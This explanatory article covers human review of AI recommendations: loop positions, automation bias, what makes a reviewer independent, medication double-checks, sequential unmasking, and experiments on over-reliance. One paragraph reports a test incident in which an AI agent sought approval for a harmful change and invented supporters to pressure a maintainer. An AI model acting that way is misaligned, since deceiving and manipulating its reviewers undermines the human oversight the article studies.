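# Independent human review of AI recommendations: what it requires and whether it can scale

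## What is human review of AI recommendations?

Human review of AI recommendations means that a person examines what an AI system proposes and can change the outcome. Organisations use it where a wrong automated decision could hurt someone. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious patch, a recruiter goes through a ranked list of applicants, or a caseworker signs off the refusal of a benefit. More recently, programmers have begun to review the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a command line and may ask permission before they run a command. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) names benefits, diagnosis, recruitment and credit as areas where automated decisions now carry real consequences. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve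 the results.

A recommendation is an AI output that proposes a decision or action which a person may accept, change or refuse. It can be a single word ("refuse"), a risk score or a line of code. The reviewer is the person who examines it, and an override is the reviewer's decision to depart from it. Authority is part of the definition. The European Union document reserves the word "operator" for someone with both the training to supervise the system and the authority to override it, and a clerk who can read the output but cannot change the result is not a reviewer in this sense. (The law has definitions of its own.)

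A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 AI recommendations a day, each to grant or refuse a claim, and 40 of them are wrong. A reviewer who worked through the same files without seeing the recommendations would get 100 wrong, so the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. A real office would have to estimate both error rates, and it would not know which recommendations were wrong.

### In, on and over the loop

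Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a phrase from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early diagram in which a loop between a sensor and an actuator (the part that moves something) widens to pass through a person. The phrase has since spread, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it through three fields where the human has different jobs. In aviation the job is to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons it is to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it is to supply material for further training.

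Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, clear up much of the resulting confusion by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, the person is *in the loop*. A judge who consults a computer's risk score when deciding on parole is in the loop, because nobody is released until the judge decides. If decisions would still be made but the person could stop or change them, the person is *on the loop*. Baum and Laux's example is an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.

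The two can look almost identical on a screen. One version of the benefits software might send a refusal letter only after a caseworker approves it, while another might send it after ten minutes unless a caseworker objects. If every caseworker is off sick, the first version sends no letters, while the second sends all of them, including the mistaken refusals.

A third position, generally called *over the loop*, is held by people who review a system's past decisions together rather than one by one, such as a senior radiologist who audits a hospital's past AI-assisted diagnoses. Baum and Laux prefer to class periodic audits as a delayed form of on-the-loop control, but they agree on the practical difference that an audit changes future decisions and comes too late for those already made. Delay alone does not make a check too late, since an office that holds a day's letters overnight and checks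 them before release can still stop every one.

One person may hold several positions at once. In the self-driving car that Baum and Laux describe, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may overrule the route (on the loop), but cannot intervene in an emergency stop and can only adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Someone can also hold a position without doing its work well. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is still in the loop, because no letter goes out without the click.

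### Four outcomes, and two ways to be wrong

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of AI advice affects people's use of it, has a name for each. The advice in the experiment was right on 75% of trials, and the overall results work out like this:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
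|---|---|---|
| AI right (75% of trials) | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental override: 20.8% |
| AI wrong (25% of trials) | Detrimental adherence: 15.3% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

Accepting a wrong recommendation is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the same definitions. The AI's advice was wrong on 25% of trials and right on 75%. The participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 of the 25 percentage points) and about 28% of the right advice (20.8 of the 75). They handled the advice correctly on about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of it.

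That comparison reflects poorly on the participants, but it doesn't make blind acceptance a form of review. A person who accepts everything has a catch rate of zero, and their score is just the AI's accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes this point about studies that treat good results as evidence of good judgement, since mere compliance with an accurate enough system also produces good results. The share of recommendations that people override is no better as a measure, because it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. In this experiment, people overrode 30.5% of recommendations, and more than two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Judging a reviewer's performance requires both the catch rate and the rate of wrongly rejected recommendations.

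Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct answer to follow wrong advice. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake anyway, so it better measures the harm done by the advice itself. The wider definition seems more useful for judging a safeguard, because a claimant whose benefit is wrongly stopped is harmed just as much if the caseworker would have stopped it without the AI.

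### Automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations. One common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which describes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Either can occur without the other. A caseworker may study a file carefully, be misled by the evidence and accept a wrong recommendation, which is over-reliance without automation bias. Another may accept 50 recommendations unread, which is automation bias without over-reliance if all 50 happen to be right.

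Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of *commission* is acting on bad advice. For example, the system recommends refusing a claim because of the claimant's earnings, and the caseworker refuses it even though a payslip in the file shows that the earnings figure is wrong. An error of *omission* is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the system recommends a grant without a warning, and the caseworker doesn't notice that the same person has claimed twice. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the caseworker to check.

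Researchers knew of these problems long before present AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where automation had left human operators to monitor the machine and take over when it failed, and had made both jobs harder. Skills fade without use, so operators are out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. And engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested part of this. In a simulated flight task, people who had only the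 instruments did better than people who had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, although the computer was very (but not perfectly) reliable. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the subjects were 80 student volunteers in a basic simulator, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is among professional pilots.

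### What review is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require a human in a decision process rarely explain what the human should do there, and that without this explanation nobody can tell whether the human is useful. They find nine possible reasons for including a human. A few are unflattering, such as preserving a job or showing that somebody has done something about a risk. Most of the more serious reasons fall under four broad aims.

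The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of the reviewers' effect, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding.

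Review can also add facts and values that the system lacks. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, software calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The software has worked as designed, so catching the problem takes someone who knows the patient. Similarly, if a claimant missed a deadline while in hospital and the file records only the missed deadline, a reviewer can't discover the reason by rereading the file. The reviewer has to be able to ask the claimant, and needs enough discretion to act on the answer.

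A third aim is to give affected people someone who can answer for the decision by explaining it and hearing their objections. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Reviewers who lack these can become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of the system and the people who built and bought it.

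Finally, review can reveal that a system has broken. Suppose a software update doubles the number of wrong recommendations in the benefits office from 40 a day to 80. A caseworker who handles 50 files a day would now see four wrong ones on average instead of two, and would have to recognise nearly all of them to suspect a change. A colleague who tracks totals could spot the change much more easily. If the extra errors are all refusals, for example, the daily count of refusals rises by 40.

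These aims call for different kinds of review, done at different times and often by different people. To stop a wrong refusal, someone must check the decision before the letter goes out. An explanation can wait until the claimant asks for one, but it requires someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Detecting a breakdown requires statistics from many files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accordingly split oversight into layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on a particular patient, a system designer watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the model to be retrained. A radiologist may be excellent at correcting reports but lack both the data and the training to watch for drift.

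The aims can also conflict. A caseworker who phones every claimant will learn things that aren't in the files, but will review far fewer cases. Crootof and colleagues note that some reasons for involving a person have nothing to do with accuracy, and that a regulator may knowingly give up some accuracy for another value, such as the dignity of the person affected.

### Two tests of success

When the aim is accuracy, Schlicker and colleagues suggest counting oversight as successful if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. They proposed these two standards after a trial in which physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose performance deteriorated.

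In the benefits office, the AI alone makes 40 errors a day and the reviewers alone would make 100. The errors that remain after review are the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept plus the right ones that they overturn. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturn 30 of the 960 right ones, the office sends out 20 + 30 = 50 wrong decisions. Review then passes the second test, because the reviewers would make twice as many errors unaided, but fails the first, because the office would have made ten fewer errors by sending out every recommendation unread.

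Which test is harder to pass depends on how well the AI is working. When the AI is better than the people, the AI is harder to beat. But suppose the AI malfunctions and gets 300 files wrong in a day, and the reviewers correct half of those but introduce errors into 20 that the AI got right. That leaves 170 errors, far fewer than the AI made, so an office that compares its results only with the AI's would record the day as a success. The claimants would still have been better off if people had decided alone.

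Gaube and colleagues describe a more ambitious standard called synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. In the benefits office on an ordinary day, meeting the first test also meets this standard, because fewer than 40 errors is also fewer than 100. All of these standards count every error equally. But a wrong refusal may cost a family its rent, while a wrong grant may cost the office a small overpayment, so an office that cares about the difference would have to count the two separately.

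## What makes a reviewer's judgement independent?

A reviewer's judgement is independent if the reviewer formed it from the evidence and could have reached a different answer from the AI's. People who call a review independent may mean any of five things: that the reviewer had their own access to the evidence, formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, was competent to do the task, could disagree without penalty, or makes mistakes on different cases from the AI. A reviewer can easily have some of these without the others, and lacking just one can make a reviewer nearly useless.

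### Five things independence can mean

A caseworker in the benefits office who reads only the AI's summary of a claimant's file can catch a recommendation that doesn't follow from the summary, but not a mistake in the summary itself. If the AI misreads a payslip and puts the claimant's earnings above the limit, the summary will support its recommendation to refuse. The caseworker may be experienced, careful and free to override, and still have no way to see the error. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, an essay on delegating work to AI agents, argues that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the approver has read the reasons on record, and that the failure is to approve an output "whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried". A summary that links each claim to a document is therefore a much better basis for review, provided that the caseworker opens the documents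 that matter.

Access to outside evidence matters even more when an agent seeks approval for its own work. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing asked a software maintainer to approve a harmful change and used invented people to press for it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer, who was human, refused. Because the agent had produced both the change and the apparent support for it, an approver who relied only on what the agent supplied would have had little reason to refuse.

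The word "refuse" at the top of the screen can influence a caseworker even if they read every page of the file. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe this danger as anchoring. A judge who sees a high risk score, for example, becomes more aware of whatever fits it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with possible matches. A face looked more similar to them if they believed that software had scored it as similar, even though the scores were random. Sterz and colleagues report that having people think about a case before seeing the recommendation seems to partly counter anchoring, though people like such systems less.

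If a caseworker writes "grant", then sees the AI's "refuse" and switches, the final answer is no longer independent. It may well be better, though, because the AI may have used a page the caseworker missed. The first answer is still on record, so the office can find out how often its caseworkers switch and whether they are right to do so.

Competence is easy to overlook because an incompetent reviewer can be independent in every other way. Someone who decides each claim by tossing a coin isn't influenced by the AI. That reviewer would be wrong on about 500 of the 1,000 files and would disagree with the AI on about 500, and the AI would be right in about 480 of those disagreements. A more realistic example is a trainee who reads the whole file and decides before seeing the AI's recommendation, but doesn't know how the rules treat irregular earnings. Competence can also be partial. A doctor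 who reviews disability claims can tell whether a medical report supports the claim, but may not know whether the claimant's tenancy qualifies. The doctor's agreement with the AI is then independent support only on the medical question.

Reviewers can lose the freedom to disagree even when no rule forbids it. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a written report. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who doubt they could explain an override well may then let a bad recommendation stand. Rank can also discourage disagreement. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation of a medicine, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*. A conflicting duty can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must guard against unfair hiring recommendations and also invite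 only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

That leaves the pattern of errors. Imagine a caseworker who reads the file, decides first, knows the job and fears nobody, in an office whose AI learned from the caseworkers' own past decisions. If they have always misread a rule about shared custody, the AI will misread it too, and the two will agree on every mistaken refusal. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recalls an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. (AI models that share training data have the same problem.)

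Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a reviewer and an AI together, so the same reviewer can be independent of one AI and not of another. Interviews and organisation charts can't show whether a reviewer is independent of a particular AI. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the AI's errors with how often the same reviewer misses known errors from another source. If caseworkers miss 30% of the AI's errors but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, where 1 would indicate independence.

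### What independence is worth in the benefits office

The office's AI is wrong on 40 of 1,000 files, and reviewers working without it would be wrong on 100. Suppose first that the two sets of errors are unrelated. The reviewers are then wrong on a tenth of the 40 files the AI gets wrong, which is 4. On the other 36, the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right, and on 96 more the reviewer is wrong and the AI is right. Every answer is either "grant" or "refuse", so two wrong answers always match. The AI and the reviewer therefore disagree on 36 + 96 = 132 files, and nothing alerts anyone to the 4 that both got wrong.

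The office's gain from those 132 disagreements depends on how it settles them. Its reviewers may also simply copy the AI on some files. The table shows how many wrong decisions remain when reviewers judge every file independently, and when they copy the AI on 60% of files, chosen regardless of whether the AI is right.

| Rule for disagreements | Independent on all files | Copies the AI on 60% |
|---|---|---|
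| Reviewer always wins | 100 | 64 |
| AI always wins | 40 | 40 |
| Each settled correctly | 4 | about 26 |

If the office always sides with the reviewer, it ends up with the reviewer's error rate and gains nothing from the AI, and if it always sides with the AI, the review changes nothing. To get the errors down towards 4, the office needs some way of finding out who is right. No real office would settle every case correctly, but the AI is already right in 96 of the 132 disagreements, so a senior colleague who takes a second look needs to be right in more than about 73% of them to improve on the AI alone. At 90%, about 17 wrong decisions would remain.

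Copying limits what any procedure for settling disagreements can achieve. The AI's 24 errors on the 600 copied files go unseen, and the AI and the reviewer are both wrong on 1.6 of the other 400, so no such procedure can bring the total below about 26. Yet copying would look like progress to an office that always gives the reviewer the last word (the top row), because its errors would fall from 100 to 64 and its disagreements from 132 to about 53 as its reviewers started to copy. Independence and the rule for settling disagreements therefore both matter, and either can be wasted without the other.

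Even reviewers who never copy will rarely reach 4, because some files are hard for everybody. Ghanem, following an older model of software failure by Eckhardt and Lee, writes the joint error rate as the product of the two separate rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the two tend to fail in the same places:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong) + covariance

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files are hard. The AI gets 30 of these wrong and the reviewers get 50 wrong. On the 900 easy files, the AI makes its other 10 errors and the reviewers make their other 50. Within each group, the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'. The AI and the reviewers are then both wrong on 15 hard files and on fewer than one easy file, so nearly 16 errors go uncaught instead of 4. The product of the two error rates still accounts for 4 of these, and the covariance between the errors accounts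 for the rest.

### Two accounts of meaningful oversight

An independent judgement does no good if the reviewer can't act on it. Sterz and colleagues therefore start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions, and consider oversight effective if and only if the person meets all of them:

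- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button provides this, unless it is broken or everyone ignores it.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
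- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and make the results worse.

Sterz and colleagues think moral responsibility requires the first three conditions together, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. People's feelings seem to roughly match this account. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an oversight experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The list deliberately leaves out competence, which means knowing what to do and being able to do it, because the other conditions already cover most of what it would add.

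An auditor who reads the benefits files without seeing the AI's answers, but only after the letters have gone out, is independent but has no causal power over those decisions. It is less clear whether a reviewer could meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions without being independent. Having one's own access to the evidence is part of epistemic access, and penalties for disagreement affect a reviewer's intentions. They treat forming a view first only as an aid to epistemic access, and they have no separate condition about errors the reviewer shares with the AI. They could reply that a caseworker who misreads the custody rule lacks epistemic access on those files, which seems right. But the caseworker would pass any ordinary inspection, and the problem would show up only when the caseworker's mistakes were compared with the AI's.

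*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it. The paper argues that a person's presence in the loop is not enough, since that person may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. It adapts a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. It then extends that process to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

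The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, so that it would behave differently if those facts or reasons were different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background failed this condition, though it gave good results until someone showed it a husky in snow. Benefits software that refuses every late claim has a similar fault if the agency means to excuse people who were in hospital.

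The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the software's engineers know that it ignores hospital letters but assume that caseworkers will deal with them, while the caseworkers accept responsibility for refusals but believe that the software reads the letters. Nobody satisfies the condition, because each group has only half of the required understanding.

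Neither condition requires a reviewer for each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance, through its design and the rules for its use. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Their definition therefore doesn't include independence, but independence explains how a reviewer could contribute to tracking. A caseworker who discovers the hospital stay and reverses the refusal makes the office as a whole responsive to a reason that the software missed, whereas one who copies the AI does not.

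### How hospitals and forensic laboratories protect independence

For decades, children's hospitals have had two nurses check medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

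Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in one children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Of those, 92.5% got a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. Only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent check. Compliance was excellent by the usual measure, but the second nurse almost never made an independent judgement. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), although each took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

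This is decent evidence that primed checks achieve little, but 36 doses are far too few to judge independent ones. When double-checking was optional, errors were less likely on the doses nurses double-checked (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may have checked when something worried them, but an observational study can't rule out other differences between checked and unchecked doses. A 2026 review by Zhao and colleagues still found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors, partly because studies often count a documented second check without examining how independent it was.

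*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best" and gives lack of staff and time as reasons nurses settle for them. Some nurses also thought a full check was pointless for a familiar patient on an unchanged dose. One said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose usually is still right, which makes the habit hard to break. Nurses don't seem to check more attentively in emergencies either. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), 29 errors were present and still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and didn't notice it.

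The wards' rule required only two signatures, so a primed check satisfied it. Forensic scientists have tried to control what an examiner sees, and when. In *sequential unmasking*, a fingerprint examiner studies and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains that an examiner who sees the suspect's print first will search the evidence for its features. Examiners may revise their first analysis later, but *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022) notes that the procedure restricts such changes and that examiners should document them. An expanded version covers all the information an expert receives. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should see only what is relevant to their task. They should begin with the evidence itself, then see the other material in order,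 starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

A benefits office could copy this directly. The caseworker would read the claimant's documents and record an answer with a reason before seeing the AI's recommendation, and would have to explain any change made afterwards. The office would also have to remove the AI's flags and highlights from the file, since those reveal its answer.

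The case for blinding a second examiner is similar. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that an examiner who knows a colleague's conclusion tends to reinforce its errors, and that laboratories should abandon verification done this way. In a 2023 proficiency test they discuss, examiners wrongly matched bullets to a gun in 19.2% of the harder comparisons. An inquiry by the examiners' professional association found that irrelevant information or expectations had swayed some of them. There is plenty of evidence for the underlying bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review of 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. There is less evidence for the remedies. Scurich and Albright call for urgent research on how well blind verification works, and *Decision-making at the crime scene*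 (2026) finds it unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking at a crime scene.

### Does independence mean doing the work twice?

A caseworker who reads the whole file and records an answer before seeing the AI's has done the job that the office bought the AI to do. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 files a day would take 250 hours. That time would prevent at most 36 wrong decisions, at about seven hours each, not counting time spent on the 132 disagreements. This may be worthwhile when a decision could send someone to prison, but it is far out of proportion to a small overpayment. The objection is correct about full independence on every file, and an office that wants it should budget for the hours.

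Checking an answer takes less work than producing one when the reviewer can test the answer without repeating the search behind it. Finding the one payslip that matters in an 80-page file takes a while, but opening the file at the page the AI cites takes seconds. The caseworker sees the AI's answer before forming a view, but the payslip is evidence that the AI didn't write, and a printed figure probably leaves much less room for anchoring than a judgement about whether a claimant is credible.

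Lumbroso suggests that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, as in "refused because March earnings were above the limit". The condition may be false, but a reviewer can find that out, whereas "refused after full assessment" gives them nothing to test.

Sometimes a reviewer can even check work they couldn't have done. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app and never needed to read its programming language, because anyone who knew what the app was for could try each function and see whether it worked. Lumbroso could verify that the app did its job, but could only read and question the agents' reasons for building it as they had. This kind of test would have missed a flaw that didn't show up in use, such as careless storage of passwords. The example is also one person's account of their own project.

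Opening the payslip has the same limit. It tests what the AI's recommendation states but doesn't reveal what it omits, so quick checks work best against errors of commission. The time they save also depends on whether the AI recommended refusing or granting the claim. If a claimant has to meet eight conditions, failing one can be enough for a refusal, and the reviewer need only examine that condition and any exceptions to it. A grant requires all eight to be met, and checking it properly may take nearly as long as deciding the claim from scratch.

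## How often do people accept AI recommendations that are wrong?

In experiments, people accept from about a fifth to more than four fifths of wrong AI recommendations, and one small study produced both figures. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists worked alone the first time. The other three times, they saw results they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. The radiologists agreed with a wrong "normal" result for a patient with cancer in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented it, and with a wrong "abnormal" result for a healthy patient in 80.5% to 86.0%.

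These rates are hard to interpret without the readings the radiologists made alone. Unaided, they had missed only 2.7% of the same cancers, so nearly all of the later misses came from the advice. But they had already sent 51.4% of the same healthy patients for a scan, so the advice accounts for only about 29 to 35 of the 80-odd percentage points. (The final analysis covered five radiologists, and only four cancers had wrong results, so each rate for missed cancers rests on 20 readings.)

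### How a wrong answer takes hold

Suppose the AI in the benefits office misreads a payslip and recommends refusing a claim. If the caseworker anchors on that recommendation, it affects what they look for as well as what they conclude. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that showing doctors a diagnosis in advance can direct their attention to features that fit it. A caseworker looking for high earnings may likewise find one month of overtime and take it as confirmation.

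A caseworker who finds something that fits the AI's recommendation may stop looking for anything that doesn't. People may also look less carefully when the AI flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They seem to have assumed that unmarked images needed less attention. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

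Sometimes the caseworker does notice that the payslip doesn't fit, and then has to decide who is wrong. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), people's reliance depends on how likely they think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Self-doubt is reasonable here because the office's AI is right in most of its disagreements with an independent reviewer, and a caseworker who knew nothing else should side with it. But the payslip is much better evidence about this claim than the AI's average accuracy is. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment often followed wrong advice while feeling less confident in the resulting diagnosis, so they seem to have had some doubt and not acted on it.

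Experience then strengthens the habit, because a caseworker who checks every recommendation will find about 24 right ones for each wrong one, and the 24 checks will look like wasted effort. Language models make it even harder to know when to check. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as everything else.

### Planted errors in medical trials

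Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran what is probably the best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the suggested ratings were all right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

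These drops are very large, but they are measured against how the radiologists did with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may be help they got from the right suggestions. Every radiologist also saw the same run of correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to the drops.

A larger trial randomised 457 hospital clinicians across 13 US states and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each fictional patient's breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a model with a deliberate systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce this drop. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites this result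 as evidence that reliance has to be tested directly.

The biased advice lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as the ordinary advice raised it. If those effects stayed the same however often the bias appeared, AI advice would improve overall accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than about one case in five. An organisation could therefore see better average results even if its staff were quite bad at resisting wrong advice.

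The clinicians in that trial used image-reading models between April 2022 and January 2023. Qazi and colleagues tested a language model, ChatGPT-4o, in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Every physician could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. Half were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the answers.

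| | No planted errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw and adjusted gaps are easy to confuse because one column has a 14.4 and the other a 14.0. All of these gaps probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it, because they average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the raw gap in reasoning scores on the other three would be about 23 points. Also, only about 70% of the physicians in the trial chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

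The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune. It doesn't show that training is useless, because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group to compare them with. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians.)

### Errors that form a pattern

Reviewers may not notice even when a system keeps making the same kind of error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were just as likely to follow either, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The fair system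 reduced gender bias in their decisions, though their own biases still had an influence.

The fairness of the outcome therefore depended heavily on which system the employer had bought. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have lacked the motive, rather than the ability, to correct the AI. Discrimination is also hard to detect when reviewing one applicant at a time, since a single unfair rejection may look plausible.

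In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. This gave them the evidence they needed to see that the classification was worthless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

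Another 118 physicians did the same task with a useless drug. The recovery rate was 70% with or without it, so the right rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest.

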